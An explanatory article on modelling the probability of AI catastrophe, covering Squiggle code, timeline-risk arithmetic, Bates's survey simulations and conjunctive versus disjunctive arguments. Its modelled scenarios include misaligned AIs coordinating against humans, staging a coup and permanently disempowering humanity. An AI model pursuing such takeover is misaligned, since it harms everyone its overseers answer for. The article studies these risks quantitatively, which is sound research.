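// Years from the start of 2027 until AGI arrives, as a 90% range
yearsUntilArrival = 2 to 40

// The same forecast as a calendar date
arrivalYear = 2027 + yearsUntilArrival

// Chance of catastrophe, given that AGI has arrived
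conditionalRisk = 0.2

// Chance that AGI arrives by a given year and leads to catastrophe
riskBy(year) = cdf(arrivalYear, year) * conditionalRisk

[riskBy(2040), riskBy(2060)]
```

The function `cdf` gives the share of a distribution below a number, which here is the chance that AGI arrives before the start of a given year. That chance is 65.9% for 2040 and 92.4% for 2060, so the risks are 13.2% and 18.5%. Squiggle's own results will differ slightly because by default it represents distributions with random samples.

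These figures are based on the year of arrival. To base them on the year of the catastrophe, with a delay of five years, the user can replace `arrivalYear` inside `cdf` with `arrivalYear + 5`. The risk by 2040 then falls to 9.0%, while the risk by 2060 falls only to 17.9%.

Squiggle's *Dist*, the reference page for distributions, defines `to` as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with 5% of its probability below the first number and 5% above the second. A lognormal distribution usually has a long right tail, so most of the probability in `2 to 40` lies towards the near end. The tail nearly disappears when both numbers are large and proportionally close, as calendar years are. Counting from 2027, `2029 to 2067` covers the same 90% range as `2 to 40` years, but its distribution is nearly symmetrical.

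| | `2027 + yearsUntilArrival` | `2029 to 2067` |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | Late 2035 | Late 2047 |
| Chance of arrival before 2027 | 0% | 3.4% |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Risk from arrivals before 2040 | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Risk from arrivals before 2060 | 18.5% | 17.0% |

The risk by 2040 differs between the two versions by a factor of more than two and a half, even though both have the same 90% range. The second version also gives some probability to AGI having arrived already. Squiggle's `truncateLeft` function can cut off those past dates, but it doesn't move the median back to 2035. A forecaster should therefore state a median as well as a range, and check that the distribution matches both.

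Both versions assume that AGI will arrive eventually. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of never arriving can multiply the result by 0.9.

The conditional risk can also be a distribution. A beta distribution is suitable because it stays between 0 and 1, as a probability must, whereas about 1% of the lognormal `0.05 to 0.6` lies above 1. Replacing 0.2 with `beta({mean: 0.2, stdev: 0.1})` turns the result for 2040 into a distribution of risks with the same average, 13.2%.

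### Two mistakes that still run

Combining a timeline with a risk requires multiplying the conditional risk by the probability of arrival by a given date, which `cdf` computes. Beginners may instead write `arrivalYear * conditionalRisk`. Squiggle will run this, because a distribution can be multiplied by a number, but the result is a meaningless distribution with a median of about 407, a fifth of 2036.

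A second mistake appears when the conditional risk depends on the arrival date, and its results look much more reasonable. Suppose the risk is 30% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 10% if it arrives later. One might take the chance of arrival by 2060, 92.4%, and multiply it by the risk for 2060, 10%, to get 9.2%. But nearly half of those arrivals came before 2035, when the risk was 30%. Each group of arrivals needs its own risk:

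```
early = cdf(arrivalYear, 2035)

// For years from 2035 onwards
variedRiskBy(year) = early * 0.3 + (cdf(arrivalYear, year) - early) * 0.1
```

The correct figure for 2060 is 18.3%, about twice as high. The mistake is easier to see in a plot than in a single number. With the wrong formula, the dated risk is 13.5% just before 2035 and drops to 4.5% when the lower conditional risk applies. Any such drop must be an error, because the probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

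### A model of AI risk and reward

One forecaster spent about two days building a large model of how AI might benefit or harm humanity, and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum to invite corrections. The model is laid out as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and Squiggle does the calculations. The inputs are the forecaster's own judgements, mostly probabilities. The forecaster added links to related questions on the prediction market site Manifold by hand, as comments in the code, so a change in a market price apparently doesn't change the result.

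The model starts with a 65% chance that by 2040 an AI can do anything a person can do on the internet, as well as the best humans. It then splits into a world with one to five agents far more capable than all others, and a world with many leading agents. The few-agent world gets 19% and the many-agent world 81%. (The post's own summary has 18% and 82%.)

For each world, the forecaster estimated how likely it was that the AIs would be averse to plans involving slavery or genocide, that their plans would benefit from people being dead or enslaved, and, in worlds with many agents, that the agents would coordinate against humans. The table shows the products of the stated figures.

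| | Few leading agents | Many leading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI by 2040 | 65% | 65% |
| This kind of world | 19% | 81% |
| AIs have no aversion to slavery or genocide | 55% | 15% |
| Their plans benefit from people being dead or enslaved | 60% | 60% |
| They coordinate against humans | Not needed | 42% |
| **Product** | **4.1%** | **2.0%** |

Two-thirds of the total comes from a world that the forecaster considered less than 20% likely. This is mainly due to the aversion figures, which are based on thin reasoning. The forecaster argued that language models so far have fairly human preferences and that companies do not want products that favour genocide, but expected a few dominant AIs to be more alien. Someone who saw no reason to expect that, and entered 15% for both worlds, would get a total of 3.1% instead of 6.1%.

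The forecaster's published probability of AI killing or enslaving people by 2050 is 3%. This is lower than 6.1% partly because the AIs must also control enough resources and carry out a successful coup. The forecaster also deliberately moved the estimate towards the median of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A reader cannot easily tell how much the calculation and this adjustment each contributed to the 3%.

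A similar adjustment, which the post calls a "bodge factor", matters even more on the reward side. The forecaster started with a 43% chance that people would end ageing by 2050, guessed that superforecasters would not go above 1%, and settled on 13%. This removes more than two-thirds of the estimate. It may well improve the forecast, but someone who disagrees with the 13% will learn little from examining the boxes.

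Some of the boxes do not affect the result. The forecaster thought that AI surpassing humans at science in 2025 would make later superhuman AI more likely, and drew a box for this, but did not know how to connect it to the rest of the model. Such a box helps readers follow the argument, as the boxes in Cottier and Shah's diagram do. In a simulation, it can also mislead readers into thinking that the result takes the consideration into account.

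The timeline affects the result only through the 65%, so an arrival just before the cutoff carries the same risk as a much earlier one, as in the 2023 MTAIR model. The forecaster asked people not to take the headline numbers seriously, and thought arguing about the next three years would be more productive than comparing estimates of doom.

### A timeline curve with a risk attached

The teaching example comes from a forum tutorial on more advanced uses of Squiggle. The tutorial points out that AGI forecasts are hard to compare because people give probabilities for different years, and suggests writing a function that gives a probability for every year.

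The example concerns advanced power-seeking AI. Its probability is zero for the first three years. After that, the chance that such AI has arrived by year *t*, counted from the time of writing, follows a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens out towards a ceiling of 60%:

**P(arrival by year *t*) = 60% × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.02(*t* − 3))) − 1)**

The remaining 40% is the probability that it never arrives. The curve reaches 26% after fifty years and 45% after a hundred. It never rises faster than 0.6 percentage points a year, which is much slower than in the 2026 forecasts from Lifland and his colleagues. The writer chose the parameters to demonstrate the method and gave no evidence for them.

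The code calculates the risk by each date by multiplying this curve by a constant conditional risk. That constant is 95% in the accompanying text but 50% in the code. The risk after fifty years is 25% with the text's value and 13% with the code's. The discrepancy is easy to find because the code is published, though a reader who looked only at the text and the chart could miss it.

The writer pointed out that the conditional risk should not be constant, since the world would be much less prepared for AGI tomorrow than in seventy years. The code already defines this risk as a function of the year, but making it fall over time would cause the second mistake described above. The last line takes the chance that AGI arrives *by* year *t* and multiplies it by the risk for arrival *in* year *t*, so it would apply the low risk of late arrivals to early ones as well. A correct version would multiply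 the conditional risk at each date by how fast the arrival curve is rising, which the program already calculates, and add up the results over time.

### Timelines without risks, and risks without dates

Other models contain only half of the calculation. One web app for AGI timelines uses squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle-style estimates. Users adjust settings such as how reliably an AI must complete its tasks, and the app then draws 100,000 samples and produces a table with the probability that AGI arrives in each year. It doesn't estimate the risk of catastrophe, so users who want that figure have to supply the conditional risks themselves.

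Cost-effectiveness models, whatever software they run on, estimate what a donor's money would achieve, so they have to include how much that money would change the risk from AI, not just how large the risk is. Two people could agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about whether a million dollars would reduce it.

In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AGI safety with preparing for the loss of industry, which might follow an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyber attack. They used two Monte Carlo models, one of which took some of its inputs from a poll of participants at an effective altruism conference. Preparing for the loss of industry generally looked like the better use of additional money, although they thought AGI safety was more important overall and should get more total funding.

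To reverse that result, they had to set four inputs in one model, and seven in the other, to pessimistic fifth-percentile values at the same time. Four independent inputs would all be that bad only once in 160,000 draws. But if the estimates share a source, one misjudgement could affect several of them, which makes the result less secure than the count suggests. For spending of about $40 million, their confidence that the preparations were the better choice was between 50% and 88%. These outputs compare uses of money and do not include risk by date.

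Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. One aim was to test whether maximising expected value implies putting existential risk above everything else. The answer can depend as much on the size of the future at stake as on the probability of losing it, so a forecaster can learn little from the result about the probability alone.

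Some models of AI safety work have no risk term. One set measures the benefit of training programmes in quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of a person's research by its quality and relevance. The modellers suggested that a later version could convert these years into basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk. This would require an estimate of how much safety research lowers the conditional risk, for which there is hardly any data.

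### Models written by a language model

SquiggleAI, a tool from QURI, uses a large language model to write Squiggle code, so people can build models without learning the language. QURI built it after finding that even highly skilled experts often struggled with basic programming and made errors in their models. The user describes what to estimate, and the program typically returns 100 to 200 lines of code within three minutes (Gooen, 2025, *Introducing Squiggle AI*). Gooen's own modelling time fell from two or three hours to 10 to 30 minutes.

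SquiggleAI has a language model draft the code, then runs it and has the model fix errors until it works. Optional later steps check for failed tests and suspicious results, and improve the documentation. A "risk" of 407 would get through the error-fixing step, since the code runs, but the check for suspicious results might catch it. A risk of 9.2% that should have been 18.3% would be much harder to notice.

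There is little evidence about how often SquiggleAI makes such errors. At launch, QURI had no quantitative measure of quality and had not set up formal evaluations, partly because most of the questions have no known answer. Gooen reported that the outputs were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that runs on the same question often gave very different results. He advised users to generate two to four versions and adjust them heavily.

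In one of Gooen's examples, SquiggleAI estimated a 24% chance of an "AGI Manhattan Project" within a decade, mostly in response to a crisis. SquiggleAI does not search the web, so the inputs came from the language model's training and the user's prompt. Gooen usually picked his examples from two or three attempts, so readers see one figure without the alternatives. If another run had given 10%, readers would learn more about the estimate's reliability from that difference than from the 24% alone.

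QURI has since moved SquiggleAI to newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports "meaningful improvements in code generation" from initial testing. This should mean fewer broken programs but may not necessarily mean better probabilities. Gooen has also proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means asking several language models the same question, with varied prompts and simulated perspectives, to measure how much the answers differ. Averaging the answers would reduce the random variation between runs but would not correct errors that the language models share, such as ranges that are too narrow.

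## Does admitting more uncertainty lower the estimated risk?

Adding uncertainty to the inputs of a model like Carlsmith's lowers its median result. The mean, which is the figure to use as the probability of catastrophe, stays the same if the inputs are independent and keep the same averages. The best-known argument that uncertainty should lower the estimate is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow. Bates surveyed people interested in AI risk and calculated from their answers that the risk was about 1.6%, which was lower than nearly all of them thought.

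He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is developed. The fund had said that an estimate of 3% would be low enough to change its direction. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, says that contest aimed to find new considerations that might affect the organisation's views. One of the organisers later wrote that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much.

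### The survey and the simulation

Bates searched for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviewers' estimates for it. He then surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

His questions differ slightly from Carlsmith's six premises. They take the invention of AGI as given and have no 2070 deadline. He also adds a question that excludes catastrophes that people deliberately tell an AGI to cause.

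| Given the steps above it, the probability that… | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| there are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| the AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
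| this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, not far from the 18.7% product.

Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the search for alien life. For each of the six questions, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

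The results cluster at the low end because one low answer is enough to make the product small. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product is only about 1.3% even if another rises to 100%. Bates thought people wrongly expect high and low answers to cancel out.

He checked whether the pattern depended on his survey. The estimated risk was below 3% in 35–40% of runs when he used only the experts' answers, or when he used the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to fit the Future Fund's question. When he varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's estimate, which supports his explanation that the skew comes from wide disagreement over the inputs.

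### Why the headline is 1.6%

The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of Bates's 5,000 results was 9.65%. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it means converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying all *N* odds together, taking the *N*th root, and converting the result back to a probability.

Such averages can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. The probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the three are independent.

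| Number of high factors | Chance of this case | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same as the product of three factors of exactly 50%. The geometric mean is 2.7%, or 3.2% if calculated from odds as Bates did. Half of the cases are at or below 0.9% and half are at or above 8.1%, so the median, conventionally the midpoint between those values, is 4.5%. A few very large products raise the arithmetic mean, but their size doesn't affect the median and they have little weight in the geometric mean.

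Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds because the arithmetic mean treats 99% and 99.99% as almost the same, although the chance of failure is a hundred times as high at 99%. For 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%.

Using the geometric mean of odds accounts for most of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates attributed to including uncertainty. The averages in the survey table are also geometric means of odds, which usually lie further from 50% than arithmetic means. The six inputs average more than 50%, so this method raises them, and their product is 18.7%. Most of the simulated products are below 50%, so it lowers their average, to 1.6%. With arithmetic means at both stages, the simulation barely changes the estimate. At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six questions and got 9.74%, while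 the simulation's arithmetic mean was 9.65%. He attributed the small difference to missing answers in the survey.

### Which average to bet on

The MTAIR team tested Bates's claim in their Analytica model by starting from Carlsmith's six probabilities and gradually adding the same amount of second-order uncertainty to each. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the median risk estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The mean drifted down slightly because the team had held each input's median fixed. Holding each input's mean fixed instead removes the drift.

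They concluded that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion for anyone who has to bet or make a decision. If the median estimate were the actual risk, people could make the world safer by becoming less sure, and research that settled open questions would make it more dangerous.

Several commenters on Bates's essay objected that the total risk cannot be 1.6%. Bates treated his runs as possible worlds, and 7.6% of them have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total.

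One commenter described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and someone who took many such bets would gain an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so anyone who relied on it would turn down good bets.

Bates replied that his results were perhaps more like a collection of forecasts than a set of possible worlds. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds by default to combine the opinions of people who are about equally well informed. However, most of his 5,000 runs mix answers from several respondents, so the runs are not the opinions of 5,000 people.

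Another commenter suggested using the geometric mean of odds to combine people's answers to each question and the arithmetic mean to average the model's results. For Bates's survey, this would give an estimate close to 18.7%, as long as each of the six combined answers remained the mean after any uncertainty was added around it. The choice of average can therefore change the estimate more than tenfold without any new evidence about AI.

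Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean. His main defence was that any single average hides the shape of the distribution, which he thought mattered more. He compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of an electrical fire each year. The owner then learns that one electrician's houses have a 50% risk and all other houses have 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying. Bates wanted funders to look for equivalent facts about AI. He thought the most informative was how likely people are to contain an AGI that tries to take power, the question on which experts and other respondents differed most.

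This is sensible advice if the distribution describes real differences between possible worlds, but Bates's survey can't establish that. One commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50%. The first believes survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The second believes alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The second person could learn a great deal from research, while the first could learn almost nothing. Both would write 50% on the survey, so the spread of answers across respondents doesn't show how much of the uncertainty research could remove.

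### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that our galaxy should apparently contain many civilisations, yet we have found no sign of any. The usual estimate of the number of civilisations comes from the Drake equation, which, like Carlsmith's argument, multiplies a series of uncertain factors. People had used a single best guess for each factor and got a large number.

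Suppose the number of civilisations we could detect is 100 times the product of the three factors in the earlier example. If each factor is exactly 50%, the number is 12.5, and an empty sky is surprising. If each factor is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average is still 12.5, but the number is below one in half of the cases, so an empty sky is no great surprise once we admit this uncertainty.

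The same mathematics applies to AI risk, but the question is different. The MTAIR team point out that whether we are alone depends on how often the number of civilizations falls below one, which becomes more likely as uncertainty increases. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends instead on the mean of the distribution. A commenter on Bates's essay imagined a god who flips a coin to decide whether the risk of extinction will be 3% or 33%. The overall risk is then 18%, the mean of the two.

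Bates's claim that the risk is probably under 3% also describes the lower part of a distribution, which is why uncertainty affects it so strongly. The claim can be true even if the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

### When the inputs move together

The mean does change when the inputs are linked, as in the earlier example of fast and slow AI progress. For two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*, the rule is:

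**E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)**

Here E means "the average of", and cov is the covariance, which is positive when *x* and *y* tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. For example, if two independent factors are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, their product averages 50% × 50%, or 25%. If they are instead always high or low together, the product is 81% half the time and 1% otherwise, so it averages 41%, and the 16-point increase is the covariance.

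If three factors always move together, their product is either 72.9% or 0.1%. The mean is then 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% for independent factors. The geometric mean is 2.7% whether the factors move together or are independent, so anyone who looks only at the geometric mean will miss a near tripling of the probability of catastrophe.

Bates acknowledged this weakness, calling his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gave the example that copying a human brain might make AGI easier both to invent and to align. He found some correlations between the survey answers, mostly involving the question on alignment, but judged them too weak to overturn his conclusion.

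Another of his checks suggests that correlations between a respondent's answers matter a good deal for the mean. He multiplied each respondent's six answers together, without mixing in anyone else's. The arithmetic mean of these products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the random mixtures. The geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the difference, but one would expect such a difference if some people are pessimistic on most questions and others are optimistic on most.

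The lowest answers also came disproportionately from a few people. Three of the 42 respondents gave three or more answers below 10%. If the survey's 19 such answers had been scattered at random, the expected number of such respondents would be less than one. Mixing spreads these low answers across many more of the products. At another commenter's suggestion, Bates reran the simulation without the most extreme tenth of the answers, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. It is unclear whether he also removed the highest answers, but either way, a few answers per question accounted for most of the difference between 1.6% and 7%.

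A commenter gave an extreme example with two people. Aida answers 10% to all six questions, which implies a risk of one in a million. Bjorn answers 99% to all six, which implies 94%. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. Picking one of their answers at random for each question gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of Aida's low numbers. Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds of their two views, 0.4%, because you can't tell from 47% how small Aida's estimate is. But someone who bets at 0.4% will lose badly if Bjorn is right.

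Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. Mixing answers from different people removes a bias if the correlation comes from temperament, but destroys information if it arises because the same fact about AI would make several steps likely. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, so 17.3% isn't clearly the correct mean either.

### Things that must go wrong and things that must go right

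Carlsmith's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that a catastrophe requires all six premises to hold. Others think the risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough, so survival requires a series of things to all go right. Uncertainty has opposite effects on the two kinds of argument. The table uses the same three factors, first as things that must go wrong for a catastrophe and then as things that must go right for survival.

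| Risk of catastrophe | All three must go wrong | All three must go right |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor exactly 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each 10% or 90%, independent: median | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Each 10% or 90%, independent: mean | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each 10% or 90%, always together: mean | 36.5% | 63.5% |

Greater uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first column and raises it in the second, and again leaves the mean unchanged. Dependence moves the mean towards the middle in both columns.

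Restating Carlsmith's premises as negatives would not turn the first column into the second, because a catastrophe would still require all six of the original premises to be true. The columns represent different beliefs about how the world works. As with the undecided gate in ASI-PATH, the choice between them affects the estimated risk far more than the amount of uncertainty does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, believes the second kind of argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's* *“Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% and called that number much too low. So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his username, explains why he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He lists what has to go right, in three groups:

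- **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use an early AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build and align the system, probably because it is years ahead or because its rivals are also careful. Governments must not get in the way.
- **The technical work.** Alignment researchers must be closely involved in building AGI. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
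- **The organisation itself.** The team must care about alignment, recognise warning signs, and tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure. It must also avoid leaks and avoid splitting into rival groups.

Soares gave no probabilities for the items and called the list a rough model, so nobody can check the 90% by multiplying them. He raised the objection that the items are correlated, so multiplying them would exaggerate the danger. He agreed, and said the main common cause is how competent humanity is, since a world that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He wrote that even a very long list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. But he thought this chance was small, partly because of how the United States government had handled COVID-19.

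One commenter noticed that the list assumes an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. In Carlsmith's argument, this is a separate premise with a probability of 40%. Someone defended the assumption in a reply, arguing that humans reason poorly compared with what is possible and citing AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human knowledge of Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. But mastering a board game is weak evidence that an AI could take over the world, because the AI would also need resources and its opponents could change the rules. Another commenter thought Soares had left out accidents that frighten governments into acting, and the possibility that AI improves slowly.

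### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's often refer to the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Somebody divides an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplies them to get a low number. Five stages at 90% give 59%, and five at 80% give 33%. Multiplying is correct if the probabilities are, but people may avoid numbers near 100% because they sound overconfident. They may also forget that each probability should assume all the earlier stages have happened. For example, if companies have already deployed misaligned AI that did over a trillion dollars of damage, the AI is probably very capable and the safeguards probably poor, so a complete takeover is more likely than it seems today. A chain of stages also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of them.

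Bates's survey gives weak evidence of this. When asked directly, his respondents gave an average risk of 23.2%. Multiplying each person's answers for the six steps and taking the same kind of average gives 2.3%. A few respondents with tiny products pull the second figure down, and Bates had not designed the survey to test the fallacy. Still, a tenfold gap within one group suggests that many of them did not derive their overall view from these six steps. The gap doesn't show which figure is better. Their direct answers may be too high because they had never thought the steps through.

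Bates disagreed that chains are inherently biased. He replied that a model should multiply probabilities where several things must all happen and add them where there are separate routes. People who think the real structure is disjunctive, he said, should publish a model that shows it. He then merged pairs of steps that might really be one and reran his simulation with four steps instead of six. Very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed. He expected the skew to remain in a model that used both structures, as long as some of its steps all had to happen.

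A disjunctive model is harder to build, which may be why he found none. The routes overlap, so the modeller can't just add their probabilities and has to estimate how likely each route is given that the others have failed. One commenter suggested building several models of both kinds and taking a weighted average of their results.

The MTAIR team thought each framing could mislead. Requiring a list of things to go right ignores the possibility that humanity will muddle through without a complete plan, as it did with earlier dangers. But many companies and governments may build AGI, and a mistake by any one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Participants in the team's workshop thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, but did not think switching to the pessimistic framing would correct this.

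A realistic model probably needs both structures because more than one AGI may be built. Bates noted that his model assumes only one, and that it would be badly wrong if containing the first did not mean containing the next. Suppose ten projects each build an AGI, and each AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through a Carlsmith-style chain. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%.

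Here uncertainty about an input does lower the mean total risk, because all ten projects share that input. Suppose each project's risk is either 0% or 10%, with equal chance, and is the same for all ten. The average risk for one project is still 5%, but the total risk falls to 33%. If there is a 5% chance that alignment is impossible for everyone, and otherwise no risk, the total risk is 5%, the same as for a single project.

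## What changes when alignment may be solved before a catastrophe?

If researchers might solve alignment before a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, the risk depends on how quickly they work and how long they have. A product of six probabilities can't represent this because it contains no dates. In his second essay for Open Philanthropy's contest, written in 2023, Bates kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration. His estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

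Bates thought that people who model AI risk argue a lot about numbers and very little about the structure of their models. He said he was no expert on AI, so he took a structural criticism from AI safety researchers and calculated how much difference it made.

### A race with several runners

Bates pictured Carlsmith's model as a hurdles race with one runner. Each hurdle is a step in the model, and a runner who clears them all can press a button that destroys humanity. Carlsmith's product of probabilities is the chance that this runner finishes, but Bates wanted the chance that it finishes before another catastrophe or a solution to alignment. An AI takeover that would have come in 2060 never happens if a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2050, or if researchers make AI completely safe that year.

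Bates's model simulates which of three events happens first. The first is a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which requires all of Carlsmith's conditions to be met. The second is a solution to alignment so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. The third is any other catastrophe. A lasting totalitarian regime can arise at any time from now on, while other causes of extinction, such as an asteroid or a virus, count only once AGI exists. Bates also includes deliberate misuse of AI in this third group, and tests for it once in runs where AI causes a catastrophe.

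In each run, the computer determines which hurdles the runners clear, draws a time for each stretch, and compares the finishing times. It draws each time by picking one answer at random from the survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates fixed the probabilities at the survey's means so that nobody could attribute the change to sampling them at random, which he had done in his first essay.

Out-of-control AI came first in 6.7% of the simulated races, about a third less than the 9.8% given by a Carlsmith-style product of the same survey numbers. The essay at one point calls this "an approximate 30% increase", but its figures show a decrease. Only part of the difference of 3.1 percentage points is a gain for humanity, because in some of these runs a nuclear war or a totalitarian regime comes first.

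Bates then fixed the date of AGI's invention and found that moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. He calculated that each year of delay raises the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1%, though he doubted that his model was sophisticated enough for this kind of judgement.

### Why median dates mislead

The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and its median date for alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment before the catastrophe, a possibility that comparing only the medians would miss. Among those who thought alignment possible within a century, the share was 65%. These two shares suggest that only about three in ten respondents thought alignment possible within a century, so the median of 2060 presumably leaves out the people who gave no date.

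Suppose ten forecasters all expect a catastrophe in 2055. Four of them expect alignment in 2045, and six expect it in 2062. The median date for alignment is 2062, seven years too late, yet alignment comes first in 40% of the runs. If six had said 2045 and four 2062, the median would be 2045, early enough to avoid the catastrophe, but the catastrophe would still come first in 40% of the runs. So using the full range of dates instead of the median can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. It lowered Bates's estimate because his median date for alignment was slightly too late.

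As in Bates's first essay, pairing one person's catastrophe date with another's alignment date affects the result if the two dates are correlated. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, a fast one with a catastrophe in 2035 and alignment in 2040, and a slow one with a catastrophe in 2065 and alignment in 2070. Alignment comes five years too late in both. But if the computer draws the two dates separately, a quarter of the runs pair the 2065 catastrophe with the 2040 solution, and alignment appears to prevent the catastrophe. Fast AI progress might well bring both dates forward, so some of Bates's reduction could come from such pairings. He could have checked this by keeping each respondent's dates together.

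Bates took the idea of a race from Apart Research, an AI safety group. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few had thought about it before, and the dates they gave ended in 2037. Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022) turned these dates into a normal distribution centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared it with Metaculus forecasts for a weak form of AGI. Alignment came first in 58.73% of the draws. The two decimal places mean little, since a footnote describes the distribution as an illustration.

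In that version, alignment must be solved before AGI arrives, while in Bates's model it can be solved any time before the catastrophe. Only one of his respondents expected alignment to be solved before AGI was invented. If each respondent's dates were kept together, his survey would therefore imply almost no chance of solving alignment before AGI, but a moderate chance of solving it before the catastrophe.

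*Safety timelines* also multiplies researchers' average estimate of doom, 28.73%, by the chance that no effective solution exists yet. With a solution 50% likely by 2037 and 90% likely to work, the risk from an AGI that arrives that year falls to 15.8%. According to another footnote, this calculation may count the benefit of safety work twice, because many researchers' estimates already assume that the work will continue.

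Bates faced the same difficulty. He tried to avoid it by treating the alignment step in Carlsmith's chain as the chance that alignment takes no work, and the separate event of alignment being solved as the case where it is hard but possible. His survey question didn't make this distinction, so a respondent who gave a low figure for alignment difficulty because they expected research to help would have helped to lower the risk at both points.

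### The race as a formula

A simplified version of the race, with rates invented for illustration, can be written in one line. Researchers find a complete solution to alignment at rate *a*, starting today, and catastrophe strikes at rate *h*, starting when AGI arrives *T* years from now. A rate of 2% a year means that an event that hasn't happened yet has about a 2% chance of happening in the next year. The model assumes that the race can end only in a solution or a catastrophe.

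For a catastrophe to happen, alignment must first remain unsolved until AGI arrives. The probability of that is e^(−*aT*). From then on both events are possible. In any short interval their chances are in the ratio *h* to *a*, so the first event is the catastrophe with probability *h*/(*h* + *a*). Multiplying the two gives:

**Risk = e^(−*aT*) × *h* / (*h* + *a*)**

With *a* = 2% and *h* = 1% a year, the second factor is one third. If AGI arrives in 5 years, the first factor is 0.905 and the risk is about 30%. If it arrives in 44 years, the first factor is 0.415 and the risk is about 14%.

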